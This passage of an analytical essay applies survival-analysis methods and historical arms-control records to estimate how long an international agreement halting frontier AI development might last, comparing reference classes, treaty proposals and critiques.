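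A fixed expiry date can also lower the hazard of failure before that date. Leeds and Savun note that members who no longer value an alliance may wait for it to expire and then decline to renew it. In their data, alliances with a specified expiry date had a 168% higher hazard of renegotiation, which suggests that states use these dates to change an alliance's conditions as well as to leave.

Some of the spikes may come from how the researchers coded the data. If an alliance needed active renewal and they found no information about what happened, they recorded it as ending on its expiry date. A smooth curve such as the Weibull would spread these endings over neighbouring years and could make a common ten-year term look like gradual ageing.

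Age can also change how much other features matter. The standard Cox model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age. In a 2003 article, Box-Steffensmeier, Reiter and Zorn advised researchers in international relations to test this assumption and, where it fails, to let the effect vary with time. The usual method adds a term that multiplies the feature by a function of age, often the logarithm. The factor then becomes

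exp(β) · t^γ

where β sets the effect at age 1 and γ sets how it changes. If exp(β) is 0.45 and γ is 0.3, a feature cuts the hazard by 55% in an agreement's first year and by 27% in its fifth. It has no effect at about age 14 and raises the hazard by 25% at age 30. A model that allowed only one factor might find no effect at all.

The standard test uses Schoenfeld residuals. For each failure, the residual is the difference between the feature's value in the agreement that failed and its expected value among all agreements at risk at the same age. A trend in the residuals with age means that the feature's effect is changing. Leeds and Savun ran this test and found no problem in their models of violation and early ending. In their model of renegotiation, three features failed the test, including democratic membership and peacetime military coordination. They added the time terms and report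 that their results did not change.

Hidden differences between agreements can produce the same warning sign. Suppose that, in the earlier mixture of fragile and robust agreements, inspections halve the hazard of every agreement that has them, to 5% for fragile ones and 0.5% for robust ones. Inspected agreements start with half the average hazard of the others. Their average is only 21% lower by year twenty and 8% lower by year forty, because inspections have kept more of the fragile agreements in force. An analyst could easily conclude that inspections stop working, even though they still halve the hazard of each inspected agreement.

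### The Lindy rule

Some forecasters skip this modelling and use age directly. The Lindy rule holds that the expected remaining life of things such as ideas and institutions grows with their age. In its simplest form, an agreement that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting another t years. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reaches a similar conclusion about intergovernmental organizations (IGOs), writing that "the older an IGO is, the older it is likely to grow".

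The reasoning behind the simple form starts from ignorance. If an observer meets an agreement at a random point in its life, there is a 50% chance that the point falls in the first half, in which case the agreement has at least as long left as it has already lasted. More generally, the probability that it lasts at least another y years is

t / (t + y)

If the annual risk of failure is 1/t, where t is the agreement's age in years, it is about 10% at age ten and 2% at age fifty. A treaty as old as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have a 35% chance of ending within the next thirty years.

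The rule can hold even if no agreement becomes safer with age, because the agreements most likely to fail tend to fail first, leaving the more durable ones in force. In the gamma frailty model with θ = 1, each agreement has its own constant hazard, yet the median remaining life of those still in force at age t is t + 1/h. With h = 2%, that is 50 years for a new agreement and 70 years for one that has lasted 20 years.

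How much remaining life grows with age depends on how agreements differ. In the mixture of 10% and 1% hazards, average remaining life rises from 55 years at the start to 87 at age twenty and 98 at age forty, but it can never exceed 100. If the hazard rises with age, remaining life shrinks, contrary to the rule. In the Weibull example with k = 2, median remaining life falls from 26 years for a new agreement to 13 at age twenty.

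The historical record gives little support to the simple form, which implies that half of the organizations that reach age ten should end by age twenty. In the earlier version of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's dataset, about 12% did, or somewhat more after allowing for those the data did not follow that long. Five of the well-known multilateral bans were in force in January 1980, at ages from about 5 to 18. Applied then, the rule would have predicted that about one of them would still be in force today, but all five are. These bans are a biased test because they are well known partly for having lasted, but the rule also greatly overestimated how often young organizations end.

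The missile treaties fit the rule better. Four of the six reached age ten, and two of those four reached twenty. But the other two, START I and New START, both expired at fifteen, on dates fixed in advance. New START was ten years old when the two governments extended it in February 2021, so under the rule it had an even chance of reaching twenty. Its text allowed only one extension, of up to five years, so anyone who had read it could have made a better forecast.

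The rule also assumes that the future will bring the same kinds of shocks as the past. An international commission ran the Cape Spartel lighthouse near Tangier from 1865 and survived two world wars in which its members fought on opposite sides. It collapsed in 1958, soon after Morocco became independent. Its 93-year record was good evidence that it could survive a war between its members, but no evidence about whether it could survive decolonization.

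The rule doesn't help with a new agreement, so the starting hazard has to come from other agreements. At age one the rule gives a 50% chance of failure within a year, far above the rate in any of these records, and at age zero it gives no estimate.

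## Which past agreements are comparable to an AI agreement

Annual failure rates for past arms control agreements run from about 0.2% for multilateral weapons treaties to 16% for the interwar naval treaties. At the lower rate, a new agreement would have a 95% chance of lasting thirty years, and at the higher rate, less than 1%. A forecast for an AI agreement therefore depends heavily on which of these past agreements the new one resembles. This is an example of the reference class problem. A future case belongs to many classes of past cases, each with its own failure rate, and the data do not determine which class to use.

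A broad class offers many failures of doubtful relevance, and a narrow one offers few. With d failures, the standard error of the logarithm of the rate is about 1/√d. That is 0.1 for a hundred failures, a typical error of about 10%, and 0.5 for four failures, a typical error of a factor of 1.6. Suppose the narrow class has the same true rate as the AI agreement, while the broad class differs from it by a factor m. The typical error from using the broad class is then

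√(0.1² + (ln m)²)

This exceeds 0.5 once m passes about 1.6. Four relevant failures therefore give a better estimate than a hundred from a class whose true rate is off by more than about 60%. But nobody can measure m before an AI agreement has failed, and no narrow class matches perfectly. Analysts can only compare the features that plausibly raise or lower the failure rate, starting with what the agreement would require.

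### What an AI agreement would demand

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, has published one of the strictest proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a halt on progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead the halt, which might last for decades.

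The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers had already passed the upper limit by 2025, when training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft also requires any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

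The draft also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and people could then build forbidden systems on hardware too small to monitor. If the research ban were imperfect, the annual risk of failure would therefore rise as the agreement aged.

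The agreement would have no expiry date. A party could leave on twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, as under the ABM Treaty. But it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes, if it tried to build superintelligence. The proposal says these conditions go beyond those its authors found in past treaties. These conditions might reduce formal withdrawals more than failures, because a government that wanted to leave could do better by cheating or by openly refusing to comply.

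The halt is meant to end once researchers can build superintelligence safely, so ending it for that reason would be a success. Past treaties offer little guidance on this kind of ending. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined the termination terms of eight agreements, including the NPT and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

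*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives control to a council of 15 states. The later proposal starts with a council of two, the United States and China, so it is more like a bilateral treaty, although nearly every other state would also have to join or comply.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder, conditional treaty. Government AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and test the models above it. Development could continue unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk, in which case states would have to ensure a pause. Among the proposals the paper reviews, the lowest thresholds for regulation range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

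A conditional treaty would place little burden on states until the first order to pause a valuable model. Years without a failure before that order would be weak evidence that the treaty would hold afterwards. States could also dispute the order, because tests of AI models are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

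Both proposals need the United States and China. In 2025, Scher and colleagues already counted DeepSeek-R1 among the models near the frontier. They estimated that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without global enforcement, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

Most frontier development takes place in those two countries, whose governments could restrain it. During a long halt, more states would probably become capable of frontier development, particularly because developers have released some strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, for anyone to download and build on. The hazard would probably grow with the number of capable states.

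### Comparing the candidate classes

The table compares five classes of past agreement with the two AI proposals. The entries are broad judgements, and agreements within a class vary.

| Class | Value given up | States able to defect | Ease of verification | Civilian use | Does one breach defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All multilateral treaties | Usually low | Most members | Varies | Varies | Rarely |
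| Security organizations | Usually low | Most members | Membership is easy to check, loyalty is not | Low | Rarely |
| Bilateral nuclear limits | High | Two | Good for large missiles | Low | Rarely |
| Multilateral weapon bans | Low to moderate | A few to dozens | From good to very poor | High for chemistry and biology | Rarely |
| Export control groups | Lost sales | Main suppliers | Poor | High | Sometimes |
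| Strict AI halt | Very high, unless leaders fear the technology | Two at first, probably more later | Better for chips than for research | Very high | Possibly |
| Conditional AI treaty | Low until a pause | Two at first, probably more later | Also depends on unreliable tests | Very high | Possibly, after a pause |

Multilateral treaties as a whole are the largest comparison class and the least relevant, because most of them require states to give up little. Security organizations are closer in subject, but many exist to coordinate allies, whereas an AI halt would restrain rivals.

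Bilateral nuclear limits most resemble a strict halt in how much value states give up and how few states are essential. The comparison is weak on civilian use, because missiles earn nothing for the economy, while a ban on larger training runs would stop companies from improving products they already sell.

Multilateral bans are more like an AI agreement in that they affect civilian uses and need wide membership. But *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, attributes the restraint on chemical and biological weapons partly to their limited military value. Armies can do most of what these weapons do with conventional ones. The paper's ratings on the eight dimensions are also its author's own judgement.

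Export control groups resemble the part of an AI agreement that would restrict the supply of chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which 42 states use to coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, has operated since 1996. Its members mostly keep the technologies and agree not to spread them, which serves their own interests, so its survival is weak evidence that states would keep a promise to stop using something valuable. The group decides by consensus and cannot expel a member, so Russia has been able to stay in and obstruct updates to the control lists.

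### Why dual-use technology is hard to limit

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, yet states have limited many of them. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two dimensions to explain why states have limited some of these technologies but not others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

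If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, states need closer inspection to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, inspectors are more likely to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. These two properties create the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model between detecting cheating and protecting secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or a weapon platform. They found 24, which they divided into 29 cases because some changed category over time.

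| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, with agreements on both | 16 cases, with agreements on most |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, with agreements on three | 5 cases, with an agreement on one |

A technology can change category, as long-range rockets did. In 1964 the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites, so Washington wanted to inspect both, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked quite different from space rockets, and the two governments agreed to SALT I without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I, so this case alone cannot separate the effect of the satellites from that of the changes in the missiles.

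Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right category a "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. One obstacle was that a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one. The only agreement in the category is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and suggest that states regulate how others use it instead of what they possess.

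This warning is serious, but it does not apply directly to a strict halt. The paper's dataset deliberately excludes technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity. The paper describes AI as this kind of enabling technology, so its forecast applies the theory to a type of case on which it was not tested.

A halt would also limit both military and civilian AI, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. They would need to distinguish forbidden training from permitted uses of the same chips, which may be easier. But inspections could still expose commercial and military secrets held in the data centres.

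Their evidence is about whether states reach agreements, and we can learn much less from it about how long agreements last. If they are right, the main risk is that a strict AI agreement never takes effect.

### What past weapon bans suggest

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, survey attempts at restraint from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They explain the outcomes by the desirability and feasibility of restraint. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value relative to how horrible or destabilizing it seems. Restraint is more feasible when the line between what is allowed and forbidden is clear, when states can comply and check on one another, and when few states need to agree.

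The summary table has 44 entries. The outcome is unknown for three, and 12 of the other 41 failed, were short-lived or collapsed. The remaining 29 had at least partial success.

That record is less encouraging when its entries are grouped by what states gave up. Scharre and Lamberth rated all four bans on deploying weapons in a particular place (Antarctica, space, the Moon and the seabed) as successes. Of the four entries that capped the numbers or deployment of warships, missile defences, strategic nuclear weapons and conventional forces in Europe, they rated only the strategic nuclear limits a success, and the last of those limits expired in February 2026.

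A halt would limit training that companies already do and research in which they compete, which makes it more like the four caps than like the ban on seabed weapons. A supporter of a halt could fairly compare the final product to seabed weapons, since nobody has built a superintelligence, just as nobody had put weapons on the seabed before the ban.

Scharre and Lamberth also find that simple prohibitions usually work better than complicated ones. They think that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, because "no AI" is much less clear than "no gas", but that states could limit particular uses. They also raise the possibility of restricting chips, as the later proposals do.

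A FLOP limit is precise, but it shares a weakness identified in other advance bans, which is that it depends on technical details that change. Rules for a new technology tend to last longer if they target its purpose, as the ban on lasers designed to blind does. Some experts cited by Scholefield and colleagues would revise a computing threshold every couple of months.

The survey is more useful for suggesting which factors matter than for proving that they do, because Scharre and Lamberth drew the factors from the same history the factors are meant to explain. They also judge success by whether states showed restraint, so an entry can count as a success even though the treaty has ended.

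### The case that precedents are workable

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists a wide range of precedents for AI governance, including the civil aviation organization, the climate science panel and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Few of these restrain rivals, so nuclear arms control provides the strongest support for a halt to AI development.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on nuclear precedents, partly because they are the longest record of hostile superpowers building ways to check on each other. START I let each side keep inspectors at certain facilities around the clock. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the nuclear record has precedents for both bilateral and multilateral treaties.

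Civilian use did not prevent these agreements either. The same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, but most states accepted inspections under the NPT. Scharre and Lamberth note that nine states have nuclear weapons today, although many people had expected 25 to 30. Advanced AI also depends on thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors could count those chips.

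The most important argument is that an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger the state that built it, so a government convinced of the danger would lose little by stopping. If both governments believed this, a halt could be more stable than a limit on useful missiles. But Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025, and a later leader might be less worried than the one who signed.

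Their draft cites precedents for its articles, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention for short-notice inspections and the ABM Treaty for protecting satellite monitoring. These precedents are good evidence that states can accept each provision, but weaker evidence that states would accept all of them together or that the resulting agreement would last. Three of the treaties the draft cites, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START I, have ended.

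In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. They found serious non-compliance or obstruction in every case, including Iran's secret nuclear work and Syria's use of chemical weapons. They concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification and would have to adapt quickly as the technology changed.

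The five cases are useful for designing an agreement but not for estimating its lifespan, because all of them lasted long enough to become well-known institutions. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran appears only as part of the history of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It took effect in 2016 and the United States left in 2018, so treating it as a sixth case would add a failure after two years.

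The biological weapons case also bears on the proposed research ban. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could monitor AI researchers partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They also hope whistleblowers would expose secret projects. The Soviet biological programme employed more than 50,000 people, but Wasil and colleagues date the first major defection to 1989, sixteen years after the programme began.

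### The case that AI arms control would be a mistake

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign an agreement and cheat. They argue that courts and public scrutiny would make American companies obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would let its own companies ignore them. An agreement that bound both sides equally on paper would therefore help China catch up.

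They also consider meaningful verification almost impossible. The same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack, and inspectors would see no change in any stockpile. They recommend that the United States and its allies deny rivals the chips, chip-making tools and skilled people that advanced AI needs, without negotiating limits on their own work.

The strongest part of this argument is that a treaty can leave the honest side worse off than no treaty if the other side is much better at hiding violations. The verification objection is strong against rules on how states use AI, but weaker against a limit on training, because training needs large numbers of chips.

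Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy also depends on tracking those chips. They describe smuggling through Singapore and Chinese attempts to reach restricted chips through cloud services. Such leaks would weaken a treaty as well as export controls, and better tracking would help both. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the Western advantage in these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, which would leave between one-eighth and one-sixty-fourth of it after thirty years.

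Their historical cases are the Versailles limits, which the victors imposed on a defeated Germany; Atoms for Peace, an American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology instead of restraining it; and Soviet arms control. The Soviet record is the closest comparison, and it supports a less extreme conclusion than theirs, which is that any treaty has "essentially zero" chance of limiting cutting-edge work in autocratic states. American officials found Soviet or Russian violations of six out of ten treaties, but only three involved forbidden weapons. Three in ten would still be a very high risk for an agreement that a single hidden project could defeat.

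### Choosing cases by a rule

The two sides reach different conclusions partly because they start from different cases.

| Work | Cases | Reason for choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Precedents for the articles of their draft | Similar provisions |
| *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* | Mainly nuclear agreements | Similar danger, a record of success and familiarity |
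| Wasil and colleagues | Five arrangements | Dual-use technology |
| Scharre and Lamberth | 44 entries | A broad historical survey |
| Dodge and Hochberg | Two arms control failures and Atoms for Peace | No rule stated |
| Vaynman and Volpe | 24 technologies | Stated rules for inclusion and exclusion |

Only Vaynman and Volpe give a rule that another researcher could apply, but it selects technologies rather than agreements. An agreement's success or failure is a particularly poor reason to use it in forecasting whether other agreements will succeed or fail.

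A better rule would use only facts known when an agreement took effect. For a strict AI halt, it might admit an agreement since 1919 if it met all of these conditions:

- It limited the possession, production, testing or deployment of a weapon or technology, and not only its use in war.
- At least two parties were competing in the limited activity, or one had an active programme that it would have to stop.
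- At least two parties could have broken the limit within about five years.
- The parties accepted the limit voluntarily.

About sixteen of the better-known candidates would meet this rule: the six missile treaties, three of the four interwar naval treaties, the two treaties on underground nuclear tests, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests elsewhere, the European conventional forces treaty, the Florence Agreement, and the biological and chemical weapons conventions. The Second London Naval Treaty does not qualify because Japan, the main rival, had refused to join. The NPT is a borderline case because it exempts five states that already had nuclear weapons.

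Ten of the sixteen agreements have ended. Counting hidden violations as failures would raise the total to twelve, because the United States has found such violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Removing the condition about competition or an active programme would add the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties, none of which has ended, and change the original count to ten of nineteen.

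Anyone who writes a rule today for choosing comparable agreements already knows how those agreements turned out, and could adjust the conditions to get a preferred failure rate. One safeguard is to publish the rule before applying it, and to apply it to a full catalogue, such as the Uppsala database, instead of a list of familiar treaties. Researchers who have not seen the end dates could then judge each agreement from documents written before it took effect. The results should include how the estimated failure rate changes when each condition is removed.

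Even a well-chosen class of past agreements would differ from a strict AI halt in how much harm a single violation could do. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban for seventeen years without starting a biological war. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could cause human extinction. If they are right, a halt would fail as soon as one hidden project succeeded, which could happen long before any state withdrew.

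## Calculating an annual failure rate for an AI agreement

The table lists the main rates from the historical record. Its last row pools the sixteen agreements that meet the selection rule for a strict AI halt of the kind Scher and colleagues propose.

| Event | Number | Exposure | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral exit of a state from a multilateral treaty | 572 | 1,856,375 party-years (assumed) | 0.031% | 0.028–0.033% |
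| Weapons programme in an NPT member | 9 | 5,662 party-years | 0.16% | 0.07–0.30% |
| Soviet or Russian violation involving a banned weapon | 3 | 161 party-years | 1.9% | 0.4–5.4% |
| Any end of a US agreement | about 1,590 | 129,518 agreement-years | 1.2% | 1.2–1.3% |
| Any end of an international organization | 218 | 17,019 agreement-years (partly assumed) | 1.3% | 1.1–1.5% |
| Any end of a two-party alliance | 260 | 3,878 agreement-years | 6.7% | 5.9–7.6% |
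| End of a multilateral weapons agreement | 1 | 615 agreement-years | 0.16% | 0.004–0.9% |
| End of a European conventional arms agreement | 18 | 962 agreement-years (partly assumed) | 1.9% | 1.1–3.0% |
| End of a US–Soviet or US–Russian missile treaty | 6 | 104 agreement-years | 5.8% | 2.1–12.6% |
| End of an interwar naval treaty | 4 | 25.5 agreement-years | 16% | 4–40% |
| End of one of the sixteen comparable agreements | 10 | 405 agreement-years | 2.5% | 1.2–4.5% |

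The three rates per party-year describe the risk from one state, so they need to be scaled up by the number of essential parties. If two parties are essential and each has a 1.9% annual chance of secretly breaking the agreement, the risk that the agreement fails is 3.8% a year. The exit rate from Schmidt's data would give only 0.06% for two parties, but it comes mostly from treaties that required little of their members.

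Of the 405 agreement-years in the last row, 104 come from the missile treaties, 72 from the two treaties on underground nuclear tests, and 63 from the 1963 test ban, which has been in force since October of that year. The biological weapons convention accounts for 52, the European conventional forces treaty for 31, the Florence Agreement and the chemical weapons convention for about 30 each, and the three naval treaties for 23.5. The ten endings are those of the six missile treaties, the three naval treaties and the conventional forces treaty.

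### Combining a broad class with a narrow one

The sixteen agreements are the most relevant record, but they include only ten endings. International organizations provide 218 endings, although few of those organizations restrained a weapon. Bayesian updating can combine the two records. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a distribution of plausible rates based on the international organizations, and revises it using the sixteen agreements.

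A gamma distribution keeps the arithmetic simple. A Gamma(a, b) prior gives each possible rate h a weight proportional to h^(a−1) · exp(−bh), and its mean is a/b. It is equivalent to having already seen a failures in b agreement-years. The likelihood of then seeing d failures in T agreement-years is proportional to h^d · exp(−hT). Multiplying the two gives

h^(a+d−1) · exp(−(b+T)h)

This is another gamma distribution, with the new failures and years simply added to the old ones. Its mean is

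mean rate = (a + d) / (b + T)

If the rate were known, the chance of surviving t more years would be exp(−ht). Averaging that chance over the whole distribution gives

S(t) = ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^(a + d)

The main difficulty is deciding how much weight to give the broad class. Using all 218 endings in 17,019 years as the prior would keep the estimate at 1.3% regardless of the arms control record, which would make sense only if missile treaties and postal unions were about equally likely to end. A weaker prior, with a = 1 and b = 77, has the same 1.3% mean but much less weight. Its 95% range runs from 0.03% to 4.8%, which covers most of the agreement rates in the table.

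Adding the sixteen agreements gives 1 + 10 = 11 failures in 77 + 405 = 482 years. The mean rate is 2.3% a year, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 3.8%. The chance of an agreement lasting thirty years is (482/512)^11, or 51%.

That interval is too narrow because the ten endings were not independent. One rough correction is to count the record at half weight, as five endings in 202 years. The mean barely changes, at 2.2%, but the interval widens to 0.8–4.2%.

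The record may also be missing some short-lived agreements. Adding the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after a little over two years, would raise the mean to 2.5% and lower the thirty-year figure to 49%. Omitting one such agreement has little effect on these estimates, but omitting five would matter.

### Changing the prior and the definition of failure

Someone who thinks an AI halt resembles an alliance could start from 6.7% instead, and someone who thinks it resembles a Senate-approved American treaty could start from the 0.5% that Nyarko's model implies. That figure may be low partly because states meant those treaties to last, and his model does not adjust for intended duration. The table gives each prior the weight of one failure and applies it to all sixteen agreements and, separately, to the six missile treaties.

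| Prior | Prior mean | Mean with sixteen agreements | Survival to 30 years | Mean with six missile treaties | Survival to 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US treaties | 0.5% | 1.8% | 59% | 2.3% | 52% |
| International organizations | 1.3% | 2.3% | 51% | 3.9% | 34% |
| Alliances | 6.7% | 2.6% | 47% | 5.9% | 21% |

A thirteenfold difference between priors changes the thirty-year figure by only 12 percentage points with sixteen agreements, but by 31 points with six, because 104 agreement-years are too few to outweigh the prior.

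The next table uses the same sixteen agreements and the same prior based on organizations, but changes the definition of failure. Five of the ten endings were withdrawals (from the ABM, INF, Washington, Anglo-German and conventional forces treaties). The widest definition also counts secret work on a banned weapon, and dates the failure to the start of that work or, for chemical weapons, to the first American finding. This adds the biological and chemical weapons conventions to the failures and moves the INF Treaty's failure back to the mid-2000s, which leaves 316 agreement-years.

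| Definition of failure | Failures | Agreement-years | Mean rate | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal only | 5 | 405 | 1.2% | 94% | 88% | 70% | 55% |
| Any ending | 10 | 405 | 2.3% | 89% | 80% | 51% | 34% |
| Any ending or hidden work on a banned weapon | 12 | 316 | 3.3% | 85% | 72% | 38% | 21% |

The thirty-year figure now varies by 32 points, so the definition matters far more than the prior for this class. For the missile treaties alone, the two matter about equally. For a halt that a single secret project could defeat, hidden violations are the most relevant failures, so 3.3% is a better starting point than 2.3%. Even 3.3% may be too low, because some violations have probably never come to light.

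None of these figures adjusts for what is unusual about AI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty proposal, Scher (2025) lists several differences from earlier arms control. Private companies do most AI development, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. Many people do not yet see AI as dangerous. More money is also at stake. Scher estimates very roughly that the AI industry is one and a half orders of magnitude larger than the market for CFCs, the ozone-depleting chemicals that governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol. These differences suggest a higher failure rate, but the danger that a superintelligence would pose to its own builder suggests a lower one.

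Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so any adjustment is a judgement. Doubling every rate in the distribution behind the 2.3% estimate cuts the chance of lasting thirty years from 51% to 28%, and halving every rate raises it to 71%. Changing the prior or the definition produces a smaller gap. Analysts should therefore state this multiplier separately, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own.

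### Averaging over uncertain rates

Suppose an analyst considers annual failure rates of 1%, 3% and 6% equally likely. These are close to the rates for organizations, for the sixteen agreements when hidden violations are counted, and for the missile treaties, respectively.

| Years | Survival at 1% | Survival at 3% | Survival at 6% | Average of the three | Survival at the average rate (3.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
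| 10 | 90% | 74% | 55% | 73% | 72% |
| 30 | 74% | 41% | 17% | 44% | 37% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 5% | 29% | 19% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 0.2% | 14% | 4% |

Averaging the rates before calculating survival gives an answer that is too low. If there were 300 agreements, with 100 at each rate, then 74, 41 and 17 of them would remain after thirty years, for a total of 132, or 44%. The agreements with the lowest rate would make up over half of those survivors, and almost nine in ten of the survivors after a century. Long-run survival therefore depends mostly on the probability that the true rate is low.

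In mathematical terms, exp(−ht) is a convex function of h: moving from 3% down to 1% adds more to survival than moving from 3% up to 5% takes away. If the possible rates have mean m and standard deviation σ, then for moderate horizons

S(t) ≈ exp(−mt) · (1 + σ²t²/2)

σ is about 2 percentage points, so the correction multiplies the thirty-year survival probability by 1.19, raising it from 37% to 44%. The gamma formula already includes this averaging. For the sixteen agreements, the averaging has little effect, giving 51% instead of the 50% from a fixed rate of 2.3%. The effect is larger for the missile treaties, where it raises the probability from 31% to 34%.

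Uncertainty raises expected survival in this way only if the average rate stays the same. If knowing less about an agreement also makes very high rates more plausible, the average rises and the gain in expected survival can disappear. The uncertainty must also be about a lasting feature of the agreement. If the rate were redrawn each year from 1%, 3% and 6%, every agreement would have some high-risk years, and the chance of surviving thirty years would fall back to 37%.

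### How long a halt would have to last

Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last for decades. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. They expect that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, world leaders would want at least some years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. In his talk, Scher says only that safe development might need "a lot of time". By contrast, he thinks plans to race ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve the safety problems.

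At the central estimate, a halt has an 89% chance of lasting five years but a 51% chance of lasting thirty. To have a 90% chance of lasting five years, it would need an annual failure rate of at most 2.1%, and several past classes of agreement had rates that low. A 90% chance of lasting thirty years would require a rate of at most 0.35%. Only the multilateral weapons agreements have an estimated rate below that, and the interval around their estimate extends well above 0.35%.

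A fixed target is somewhat artificial, because nobody knows when the work will be finished. An alternative is to treat success as a competing event. If researchers have a constant chance g of finishing in any year and the halt has a failure rate h, the probability that success comes first is

g / (g + h)

With h = 2.3%, this is 68% if g is 5% a year (an average wait of twenty years) and 47% if g is 2% a year (an average wait of fifty years). Doubling g has exactly the same effect as halving h, so speeding up safety research improves the odds in the same way as making the agreement more durable.

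### A rising path and a falling path

These estimates assume a constant hazard. The general evidence on whether the risk of failure rises or falls as an agreement ages is inconclusive, but there are reasons specific to an AI halt why it could do either.

More efficient technology would raise the hazard. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from their proposed 16 H100 chips to less than one within three years. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the research they cite, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving by itself, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also warn that AI able to automate AI research could find more efficient algorithms and so offset limits on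 hardware.

The draft's research ban could slow this progress, but Scher describes checking compliance with it as one of the weak points of the plan.

Converting falling costs into a hazard requires a guess about how many more states could then break the agreement. Suppose each tenfold fall in cost doubles that number, and the hazard rises in proportion. If the cost falls by a factor of c each year, the hazard is

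h(t) = h₀ · exp(kt), where k = ln 2 · ln c / ln 10

and the total hazard up to year t is

H(t) = h₀ · (exp(kt) − 1) / k

If cost falls by a factor of three a year (c = 3), the hazard doubles about every two years and reaches 27 times its starting level by year ten. If the research ban slows the fall to a factor of 1.2 a year, the hazard takes almost thirteen years to double. On the same assumption, a single advance as large as the transformer would immediately raise the hazard by about 80%.

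The hazard might fall over time as inspectors gain experience and governments build their policies around the limits. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. They also hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms built into chips will eventually reduce the need for inspections.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put more emphasis on domestic politics, and argue that AI agreements would need coalitions of supporters that outlast elections. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was no longer in force two years later, and an assessment of companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, which found average compliance of 53%. Neither case is an international agreement, so they do not belong in the count of failures, but they give little reason to assume that commitments on AI become secure with time.

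For the falling path, suppose the hazard starts at 2.3% and declines towards a floor of 0.5%, with the gap closing by about 10% a year:

h(t) = 0.5% + 1.8% · exp(−0.1t)

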